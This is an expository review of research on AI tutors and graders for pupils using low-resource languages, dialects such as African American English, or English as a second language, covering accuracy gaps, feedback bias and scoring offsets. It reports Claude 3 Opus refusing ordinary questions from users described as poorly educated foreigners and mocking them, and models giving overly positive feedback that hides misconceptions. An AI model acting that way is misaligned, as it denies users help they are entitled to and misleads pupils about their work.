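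Small models still struggle to write out a solution in a low-resource language. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) gave two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models mathematics problems in English and asked for the working in another language, so any loss came from writing the steps rather than from misreading the question. It scored, from 0 to 1, how often the steps established the intermediate points that a solution needs. On problems of medium difficulty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 in English, 0.74 in French, 0.19 in Telugu and 0.12 in Swahili. Its rate of steps that damaged the solution rose from 0.04 in English to 0.47 in Telugu and 0.69 in Swahili. Doubling the model's size raised the Swahili score only from 0.12 to 0.28. Faulty steps matter more in tutoring than in an exam, because a pupil reads them.

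Misreading a problem can also make an otherwise correct explanation wrong. In *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Claude read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in an English problem and calculated a speed of 0.004 metres per second. In Sinhala and Tamil, two languages of Sri Lanka, it read the same expression as two seconds and got 4 metres per second. A tutor that made this mistake would tell a pupil with the right answer to change it. Accuracy was as low as 52% on optimisation problems in Tamil, but there were only 25 problems of each type, so the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

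Models differ widely in teaching skill. Oxford University Press tested nine models on L2-Bench, a set of 1,000 tasks in second-language teaching. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 85.5%, and Mistral's Magistral Small scored lowest, at 50.7%. The models did much better on structured tasks than on open-ended ones. These scores compare models and types of task, so they don't measure the gap between languages.

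### When the tutor knows the pupil's first language

A tutor's behaviour can change even when the language of the conversation does not. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) ran tutoring conversations in English, keeping the question and the simulated pupil the same and varying only what the tutor was told about the pupil. In one pair of conversations, the tutor was told in one that the pupil's first language was English and in the other that it was another language. The question bank had 907 mathematics questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry, and the five tutors ranged from small open models to GPT-5-mini.

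A separate model judged whether the tutor, in each turn, located the pupil's mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a clear next step and corrected the pupil in a suitable tone. Three human annotators labelled 180 turns, and the model agreed with them at rates between 0.79 and 1.00, depending on the criterion.

To measure the effect on a criterion, Zhao and colleagues ranked the differences between paired conversations by size and calculated

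r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

where W⁺ is the sum of the ranks that favour one group of pupils and W⁻ the sum for the other. If the differences balance, r is 0. If they all favour one group, it is 1 or −1. They treat values beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. The largest effects of first language were in physics, at 0.281 for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. Gender and family income had smaller effects.

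These figures average the absolute value of r over the five criteria, so they show that teaching differed but not which pupils got the better version. It also means that chance differences never cancel out. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, and with that many pairs, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08, or more if many pairs tied. The DeepSeek result is well above that, but the GPT-5-mini result is less certain.

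The effect of first language was larger in TutorRL-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B trained specifically to tutor, than in the original model in all three subjects. In mathematics, it was 0.144, compared with 0.069 in the original. Real pupils may behave differently from the simulated one, a small Llama model that Zhao and colleagues instructed to show low motivation.

### Warmer in Hindi, more challenging in Russian

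Equally correct feedback can leave a different impression in different languages. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages people use most on its website. In each conversation, the user had asked one of three Claude models for something without a single right answer. Claude itself labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and a statistical method grouped values that tend to appear together. One resulting scale runs from warmth to rigour.

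Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas and work. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Its explanations tended to be deeper in English and briefer in Arabic.

The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the difference is not simply due to Hindi speakers asking for encouragement more often. It cannot rule out other differences between the conversations, because they were not matched across languages. Claude may also apply the labels differently in different languages, for example by treating an ordinary Hindi courtesy as a sign of warmth. The four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in the values. The reply a pupil gets depends far more on what the pupil asked than on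 the average for the language.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. Similarly, a pupil who asks in Hindi about a school essay or science project might first be told that the idea is promising, while one who asks in Russian might first be told that a claim needs evidence. If the tool makes both points in both languages, the difference is mostly in tone, and the warmer version may suit a discouraged pupil better. It becomes a problem if the tool gives praise instead of the correction.

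That risk is real because models already tend to praise weak work and overlook the misconceptions behind it. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared feedback from university teachers with feedback from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models. On answers with the lowest grades, teachers identified a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, and the models in only 5% to 7%. More than 80% of the models' comments were positive, and their tone hardly changed with the quality of the answer. The models suggested improvements in 60% to 77% of their comments on weak answers, compared with 3.3% for teachers. A pupil could therefore get a friendly list of things to add without learning that the central idea was wrong, and an even warmer tone in Hindi or Arabic could make that harder to notice.

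Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that the kind of text available in each language may also matter. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, suggests that the human ratings developers use in training may contribute too, since they come mostly from English speakers. Anthropic also has not decided how much of the variation to remove, because conversational norms differ between languages, and a reply that sounds helpfully direct in Russian might sound rude in Hindi.

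## What happens when a learner uses a regional dialect?

Some pupils speak English at home and at school, but not the variety their textbooks use. Most research on dialect and language models concerns African American English, which has more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

### How dialect grammar works

Where standard English has "She is always studying", a speaker of African American English might say "She always studying", without "is", or "She always be studying", in which "be" marks a habit. Both forms follow rules. "She be studying" describes a regular activity, so it would be wrong for someone who is studying for the first time this term. Speakers leave out "is" only where standard English could shorten it to "'s", so "She studying" is grammatical but "I don't know where she" is not. Standard Russian and standard Arabic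 also leave out "is" in the present tense.

Other features are similarly regular. "Y'all" is always plural, whereas standard "you" can mean one person or several. "It" can replace "there", as in "Which disease occurs when it is not enough hemoglobin in the blood?" In "ain't nobody", two negative words express a single negative meaning, as in standard Spanish.

Washington and Seidenberg call bridging the home and school varieties of English one of the major language tasks for children who speak African American English. In 1979, a US federal court ordered the Ann Arbor school district in Michigan to take pupils' home dialect into account when teaching them to read. A tutor has to understand a pupil's questions in either variety, though how a grader should treat dialect in an essay is a separate question.

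### Questions rewritten by rule

One way to test for a dialect gap is to automatically rewrite existing exam questions in dialect. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules from an online atlas of English varieties. They converted three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. They rewrote the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English, and left the answer options and any accompanying text unchanged.

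The three models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, were small or mid-sized. In one example, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "5 over 10" when asked which fraction is greater than 2 over 5. When the question read "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?", it chose 4 over 10, which equals 2 over 5.

Most drops in score were small. Across all BoolQ questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.7% in standard English, 85.9% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English. On SciQ, it scored 97.7%, 97.0% and 96.1%. The largest drop was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English.

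Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time and identified three that several varieties share. On the questions each rule could change, using "it" for "there" lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, using "y'all" lowered it by 1.3, and dropping "is" before a noun lowered it by 1.0. In African American, Appalachian and Southern English, each of these rules alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions it affected. Developers might therefore recover much of the loss by working on a few constructions.

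Text rewritten by a program only approximates how people write. Multi-VALUE deliberately uses rare features more often than speakers do, which could exaggerate the loss. But it changes only grammar, so it misses differences in vocabulary and phrasing.

### Two ways to count the loss

Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score dropped with African American English, by 2.3 points in one calculation and 7.7 in another. Neither figure exactly measures the gap on matched items.

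The first count compares the model's score on the questions that the rules changed with its standard English score on the whole set. For Chicano English, the rules changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions, and those were harder than average. In standard English, GPT-4o-mini got 66.5% of them right, compared with 71.5% of the whole set. This difference in difficulty, rather than dialect, accounts for 5 points of the reported 6.1-point loss.

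The second count is the number of questions the model got wrong in the dialect, out of those it answered correctly in standard English. The table shows both counts for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU. The middle column compares the two varieties on the same questions, using the published numbers of correct answers.

| Variety | Reported loss, all changed questions | Loss on the same questions | Loss among questions answered correctly in standard English |
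|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 6.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Appalachian | 2.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Southern | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| African American | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Indian | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Singaporean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The last column overstates the gap because it ignores questions that the model gets right only in the dialect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each variety. Let *a* be the number it gets right only in standard English, *b* the number it gets right only in the dialect, and *c* the number it gets right in both. Then

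gap = (a − b) / 100

conditional loss = a / (a + c)

If the model gets 80 questions right in each variety, and 75 of those questions are the same in both, then *a* and *b* are both 5 and *c* is 75. The gap is zero, but the conditional loss is 5/80, or 6.25%. The conditional loss can never favour the dialect, because the standard score is 100% by definition.

The same thing happened in the real data when the questions changed to African American English. GPT-4o-mini lost about 610 correct answers but gained about 400 on questions it had previously got wrong. The effect is strongest for weak models, which often guess. Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy falls by up to 20%. The largest conditional loss in their results, 21.6 points, was for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. Its overall accuracy there was 34.1%, the same as in standard English.

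The conditional figure is still useful because it measures how often a pupil would miss out on an answer that the model can give. But rewording a question within standard English would also change some answers, so a fair test of dialect would have to subtract that effect.

### Questions rewritten by speakers

People who speak a dialect can rewrite questions more naturally than a program. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests. The resulting set, ReDial, covers programming, logic, mathematics and planning. Other speakers checked that each version sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information had changed. One mathematics problem about a school trip ends with "How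 much money John be missin' if he got $50".

Lin and colleagues tested the models in late 2024, first with only the question and then with an instruction to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 always reasons before answering, so it has only one result.

| Model | Standard English, question only | African American English, question only | Gap, question only | Gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
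| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 8.6 |

These gaps are much larger than most of those from Multi-VALUE, but they are averages across tasks with very different gaps. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's overall drop came from the planning questions, which ask for the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps. Its score on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

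In mathematics, GPT-4o's score barely fell when it was given only the question (93.3% to 93.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.0% to 93.0%, and o1's from 94.7% to 92.3%. The published results list these scores under logic, evidently because the mathematics and logic headings were swapped. Each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the 300 mathematics questions, and several are impossible with the 362 logic questions.

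One possible remedy is to have the model rephrase the question in standard English before answering it. Lin and colleagues found that this generally raised scores in both varieties, but models still did worse on dialect questions with rephrasing than on standard English questions without it. Rephrasing also made the replies longer, so a dialect speaker would pay more than a standard English speaker for less accurate answers.

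Unfamiliar text does not fully explain the gap. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until they were at least as hard for models to predict as the dialect questions, yet the larger models still did worse on the dialect. Using rules to add dialect grammar to the standard questions also lowered scores, but by less than dialect speakers' rewrites did. Some of the words that best predicted GPT-4o's failures were ordinary ones such as "up", which speakers used in phrases like "wrap it up" where the original had "encode".

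But dialect may not be the only cause of the difference. The speakers also made the questions chattier, adding phrases such as "feel me?", and rewrote the instructions for formatting the answer. A model might solve a problem correctly but be marked wrong because it misread the rewritten instructions. Testing models on the same questions in very informal standard English would show how much of the gap comes from style.

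### Have newer models closed the gap?

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the ReDial test on newer models after correcting inconsistencies in the questions. All eight models still did worse in African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, they lost 1.5 to 5.7 points. Six of the models appear below.

| Model | All tasks, standard | All tasks, dialect | Mathematics, standard | Mathematics, dialect |
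|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 96.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 88.3% | 77.0% |

GPT-5.5's error rate was 3.1 points higher in the dialect, rising by about a third from 8.9% to 12.0%. In mathematics, its 2-point gap amounts to only six questions. When Yang told it to answer without reasoning, it scored 76.3% in mathematics in standard English and 69.3% in the dialect. Answering without reasoning lowered accuracy, as it did on the PISA questions, and here the drop was larger in the dialect.

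A dialect of English may now be a bigger problem for GPT-5.5 than another language. Its language gap on Romanou and colleagues' exam questions was at most about one point. The dialect gap was measured on different questions, so the two are not directly comparable, but a developer who has tested a tool only across languages could miss the larger dialect gap.

Extra tokens are unlikely to be the main cause. African American English needed only about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, a much smaller difference than for Telugu or Amharic. Yang also made nine small models read the questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. The dialect text was harder for all nine to predict, which suggests that the problem comes from what they learned during training.

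Yang also compared the effect of dialect with the effects of typing errors and machine translation. In small models, dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while each of the other changes lowered it by at most 1.2. The result for typing errors agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding. The result for translation is harder to believe, because the languages included Khmer and Yoruba, and small models usually lose far more accuracy in low-resource languages.

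A model may also understand a dialect but not write in it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on text from real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six favoured standard English overall, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. If a pupil asked such a model to continue a story whose characters speak African American English, it might switch them to standard English.

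*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on was very good at spotting dialect features, scoring 0.91 out of 1. But when the models had to write the next turn, all of them used less of the dialect than the human speakers, and Gemini with reasoning used the least. This may not matter much for a tutor, since many pupils would find it odd or even mocking for a program to imitate their speech. *DiaLLM* (2026) investigates further training on dialect text, which could aim to improve understanding, make the writing more natural, or both.

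### Dialects of other languages

Home and school varieties can differ much more than they do in English. Schools across the Arab world teach reading and writing in Modern Standard Arabic, but children grow up speaking Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional variety. Even a basic word like "what" is different, *mādhā* in the standard variety and *eh* in Egyptian. An AI tutor that scores well on exam questions translated into standard Arabic may still fail to understand a pupil in Cairo who types in Egyptian Arabic.

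Pupils in German-speaking Switzerland speak Swiss German but mostly write standard German. In Bangladesh, people in Sylhet and Chittagong speak varieties that differ strongly from textbook Bangla. Creoles raise a related problem. Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French but is a separate language with its own grammar. A tool that treats it as faulty French would misunderstand the question and misjudge the pupil's ability.

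Singaporean English, which has strong creole characteristics, had the largest accuracy losses in most of Pan and colleagues' comparisons of English varieties. Several of its grammatical rules also lowered accuracy more together than separately. On questions where speakers could drop a preposition, drop "is" and use "one" to introduce a description, the three changes together lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 points for the sum of their separate effects.

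Dialects that are further from the standard language, with less text and no fixed spelling, could well show larger gaps than African American English, but the English results cannot show how much larger. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that found problems with non-standard dialects in translation and sentence analysis, but that research used models older than today's chatbots. They also cite a 2024 survey of German dialect speakers as evidence that people would rather use their own dialect than switch to the standard language.

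### Reading aloud to a tutor

Younger pupils often speak to a tool instead of typing. A reading tutor, for example, shows a sentence, records the child reading it aloud, and uses speech recognition to transcribe the recording. It then treats any difference between the transcript and the original sentence as a possible reading mistake, so a recognition error can look like an error by the child.

Children's speech is hard for speech recognition systems even without a regional dialect, because children's voices differ from adults' and their pronunciation is still developing. Education Week (2025) reports that companies have to train the systems on children's voices and teach them to ignore classmates talking in the background. Dialect adds to the difficulty. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that commercial systems made about twice as many errors with African American speakers as with white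 speakers. In a more recent comparison by Georgia Tech, transcriptions were least accurate for speakers of Chicano English and Spanglish, a mixture of Spanish and English. Error rates were highest for men from minority groups, while women who spoke minority dialects sometimes had lower error rates than speakers of standard English.

Those error rates are not specific to children or reading tutors, but a hypothetical example shows why they matter. Suppose a child reads 100 words and gets five wrong, and the tutor catches four of the five. If it also flags 3% of the correctly read words as errors, the child gets about three false corrections and four real ones. If the false alarm rate doubles to 6%, the child gets nearly six false corrections, so most of the corrections are wrong.

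Many speakers of African American English pronounce "passed" like "pass". A child who reads "She passed the school" that way may have understood the past tense or missed the ending. Both sound the same, so a teacher would have to ask the child when the event happened. Always correcting the pronunciation will frustrate a child who understood the tense, but making the tutor more lenient would not solve the problem, because a tutor that never corrects it will miss real mistakes.

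Misplaced corrections also occur for reasons other than dialect. In September 2026, LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* described a girl in New Mexico who stumbled over the word "usually" while using Amira, an AI reading tutor. Her mother said the girl knew what the word meant and only had trouble reading it, but Amira prompted her to spend time defining it. Nothing in the account suggests that dialect was involved.

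Speech recognition errors can affect assessments as well as lessons. New Mexico's education department requires schools to assess the literacy of pupils from kindergarten to second grade with Amira three times a year, although districts can now choose an alternative. If speech recognition worked less well for some dialects, such an assessment could make competent readers look weak.

In *Towards Inclusive Low-Resource Speech Technologies*, a dissertation on educational tools for children who speak African American English, Johnson (2024) suggests automatically identifying a speaker's characteristics so that feedback suits the child's age, language and dialect. This could prevent some false corrections. But if a tool passes this information to a language model, the model may also treat the child differently.

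### When only the description of the learner changes

A model can give a worse answer to the same question because of what it was told about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions from SciQ and from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and speaks English that is "not fancy".

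All three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, did significantly worse on TruthfulQA with a biography describing a non-native speaker than with no biography. The evidence was weaker on SciQ, where GPT-4 showed no significant drop.

Another experiment varied education and country separately, using pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

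| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, little education | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Adding a biography barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. Claude's accuracy dropped sharply only for the Iranian with little education, so neither nationality nor schooling alone explains the drop. Llama did much worse with any biography, even that of the highly educated American, which suggests that the extra text itself lowered its accuracy.

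Part of Claude's loss came from refusals. Averaged over both sets of questions, it refused to answer foreign users with little education 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues also examined responses to less educated users by hand and found mocking or condescending language in 43.7% of them. When asked how the water cycle ends, Claude gave the right explanation in broken English.

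The biographies are exaggerated, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. The ones for non-native speakers were written in broken English, so the models may have been reacting to the style as well as the information. Few real pupils would introduce themselves this way, but a tutoring tool might add a note about a pupil's language or school record to every prompt, or retain such details from earlier conversations.

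All three models are now old, so their accuracy figures are not a reliable guide to current ones. But Zhao and colleagues' 2026 tests of tutors showed that newer models still react to descriptions of the learner. A school can reduce the risk by giving the model only the details it needs, such as the year group and topic, and leaving out the pupil's background.

A pupil's own wording may also affect the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for help with writing, produced 190,911 versions that differed in fluency, and compared the replies of 34 open models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they tended to match the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, and the least fluent requests got noticeably worse replies than the most fluent ones. A pupil who is still learning English and asks for a model essay may therefore get one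 that is spelled correctly but is less useful to learn from than the one a fluent classmate gets.

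## Are second-language and dialect writers graded and advised fairly?

Grading is unfair when trained human graders judge two groups' work equally good but an automatic grader gives one group lower scores. Suppose two essays, one by a German speaker and one by a Japanese speaker, both earn 4 out of 5 from human graders. If a tool gives them 4 and 3.5, that could be a single mistake. If the same thing happens across hundreds of such pairs, the tool has an offset against Japanese speakers:

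offset = average tool score of group A − average tool score of group B, among essays with the same human score

The last condition matters because groups can differ in how well they write. A lower average for Japanese speakers is not unfair if their essays are weaker. The formula also works only if the human scores are right. If the graders undervalue one group's writing, a tool that copies their scores perfectly will have an offset of zero and still be unfair. This is a realistic worry, since *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites research linking teachers' lowered expectations to stereotypes about English learners.

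### An offset between first languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) made this comparison with 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, including 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. At least two trained raters scored every essay from 1 to 5, but the public data give only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

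The automatic grader was Gemma-3-27B, which Gayed had fine-tuned on 480 essays about two other topics. It put 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the human raters did, and all but two of the others in a neighbouring band. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model scores in half-point steps, so a gap of 0.30 has the same effect on the average as taking half a point from 60% of the East Asian writers.

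The last column of the table shows how far each group's scores were above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Essays that humans rated high | Share of those that the model also rated high | Score relative to band average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
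| Turkish | 35.8% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

The model's scoring disadvantaged strong East Asian writers most. Of the essays that humans rated high, the model rated 44% of those by East Asian writers as medium, compared with 21% of those by European writers. Of the essays they rated low, it rated 51% of the European ones as medium but only 34% of the East Asian ones. A school that checked only overall agreement would miss this, because the model agreed with the human raters slightly more often for Japanese speakers (79.1%) than for German speakers (76.5%).

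The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the offset, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of them. Gayed considers two other explanations. One is that the bands are too wide to show real differences in quality. If German speakers' essays in the high band mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers' a 4, the model should score them differently. The table partly supports this, because the languages with the most high-rated essays also tend to have the highest relative scores (rank correlation 0.96).

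But wide bands probably don't account for the whole offset. If scores in each region follow a bell curve that fits the published band shares, European writers in the medium band should average only about 0.1 points more than East Asian writers, not 0.33. Random errors by the human raters could explain some of the rest, because an essay from a stronger group is more likely to have been placed too low than too high.

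The other explanation is that the model gives more weight than the scoring guide does to features linked to a first language, such as how writers organise an argument or which errors they make. The raters' original scores, or a second set of human ratings, would help to tell the two explanations apart. Gayed also cites a 2025 study in which Liu, Qi and Lu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and found that it, too, overrated German speakers. They used essays from the same collection, so their result suggests that the pattern isn't specific to Gemma, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

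Other research has found smaller differences. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on essays from a Cambridge exam for upper-intermediate learners. The models were not fine-tuned and saw three scored examples. Their errors were about the same for Asian and non-Asian writers on letters and argumentative essays, and differed by up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. Grouping writers only as Asian or non-Asian can hide offsets in opposite directions, such as those for Hindi and Japanese speakers in Gayed's results. Still, a large offset against East Asian writers does not seem inevitable.

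### Can a grader tell who is writing?

Leaving a pupil's first language out of the prompt may not hide it from the model, because the essay can reveal it. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12 and asked it to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o then scored the essays from 1 to 6 in separate sessions, without access to its guesses.

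GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was native or non-native about 82% of the time. Always answering "native" would have been right 90% of the time, because only 561 of the writers were non-native. GPT-4o did better than that rule only on the topic of distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It was right about 86% of the time there, compared with 75% for the rule.

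When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its scores for non-native writers were further from the human scores than its scores for native writers, by an average of 0.21 points. When it had guessed wrongly or was unsure, its scores for non-native writers were slightly closer, by 0.04 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that bias is more pronounced when the model recognises a writer's language background.

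This doesn't show that the model changes a score because it has inferred the pupil's background. The writers it correctly identified as non-native were probably those whose English differed most from that of native speakers, and their essays may be harder to score. The 0.21 points also measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so some of these writers may have received scores that were too high. A better test would keep the essay the same and change only what the model is told about the writer.

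### The same essay, different advice

Tan and colleagues ran that kind of test on feedback instead of scores. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models to comment, in the role of a middle-school English teacher, on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence about the pupil, such as "The student has an English language learner designation."

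With the label, GPT-4o's feedback focused more on the pupil's English and less on the pupil's ideas. A typical comment was "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." GPT-4o was more likely to make comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim" when the label was absent.

Tan and colleagues looked for such shifts systematically by comparing how often each word appeared with and without the label. "Spelling", "vocabulary", "tense" and "mistake" became more common with the label, while "evidence", "reasoning", "counterargument" and "potential" became less common. The 20 words most typical of feedback for English learners made up 4.9% of the relevant words without the label and 8.7% with it. The researchers had picked those 20 words because they were more common with the label, so some increase was certain, and the change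 in subject matter is better evidence than the percentage.

Labels for race and ethnicity also changed the advice. Compared with pupils described as White, pupils described as Hispanic got more comments about formal language and vocabulary, much like English learners, although the prompt didn't describe them as learning English. Pupils described as Black got more praise and fewer comments about evidence, unclear writing or grammar. Giving the model only a name associated with a group had smaller and less consistent effects.

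A teacher may have good reason to concentrate on grammar with a particular pupil. Tan (2026) accepts this in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, but points out that teachers decide from what they know about each pupil. The models applied the same pattern of feedback to everyone with the label, including pupils whose essays had few language errors. The study did not measure whether the comments were accurate or whether pupils learned less from them, and it tested models from 2023 and 2024. A teacher who wants help with a pupil's English can ask for it directly instead of giving the model a label, for example by requesting two comments on the argument and two on grammar.

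### Essays in Estonian and handwriting in Indonesia

Research on grading in smaller languages mostly examines the more basic question of whether models can grade at all. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) uses essays from Estonia's 2024 trial exams for grades 9 and 12. The researchers obtained 1,559 essays and analysed the 1,545 that two people had graded. The models scored each essay from 0 to 3 in each of nine categories, for a maximum of 27 points.

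In grade 9, GPT-4o's total differed from the human average by 2.7 points on a typical essay, the smallest error of the five models. Grade 12 essays were harder for the models to grade. GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 4.7 points more than the human graders, whose average was 13.9, and telling it to be stricter only reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too strict in grade 9 and too generous in grade 12. A model that is too generous to everyone does not favour one group of writers, but the results become unfair if it grades some schools and people grade others.

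In the study by Karjus and colleagues, between 36% and 68% of the models' total scores were within the range set by the two human graders, depending on the model and school grade. These results are weaker than the study's conclusion that the models can match human graders and always stay within the range of human scores. The human scores are also an imperfect standard. In the actual grade 12 exam in 2024, 8.5% of the essays needed a third grader because the first two disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

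The study has no matching English essays, so it cannot show whether the models grade Estonian less accurately than English. Estonian correction tools combined with a simple statistical model did better than the language models on punctuation, spelling and formatting, especially in grade 12. Schools that use a smaller language could therefore use dedicated software for those categories, where it exists.

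Many pupils still write their answers by hand, which adds another source of error. Aisyah, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) collected 646 answer sheets from fourth-graders at six Indonesian schools for *Evaluating Vision–Language and Large Language Models for Automated Student Assessment*. The pupils answered mathematics questions in Indonesian and English questions in English. GPT-4o read the scanned sheets, then GPT-4o and three other models graded the answers.

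GPT-4o's transcription matched the teachers' exactly for 65% of the short English answers but only 25% of the short mathematics answers. Its scores for short mathematics answers were off by an average of 2.9 points out of 100 when it graded from the teachers' transcriptions, and by 16.3 points when it read the handwriting itself. A pupil could lose marks for a correct answer that the model had misread.

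Even with the teachers' transcriptions, GPT-4o's average error on short English answers was 2.4 points for pupils at urban schools and 21.2 for those at rural schools. The other three models were also much less accurate for rural pupils. In mathematics, three of the four were more accurate for rural pupils. Aisyah and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with the way rural pupils wrote English. That would fit the results, but the study included only three schools of each kind, and the average errors don't show whether the rural pupils' scores were too low or too high.

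### Detectors that mistake learners for machines

A pupil can also get into trouble if software wrongly flags their essay as AI-written. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the US ones, according to a later summary in *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026).

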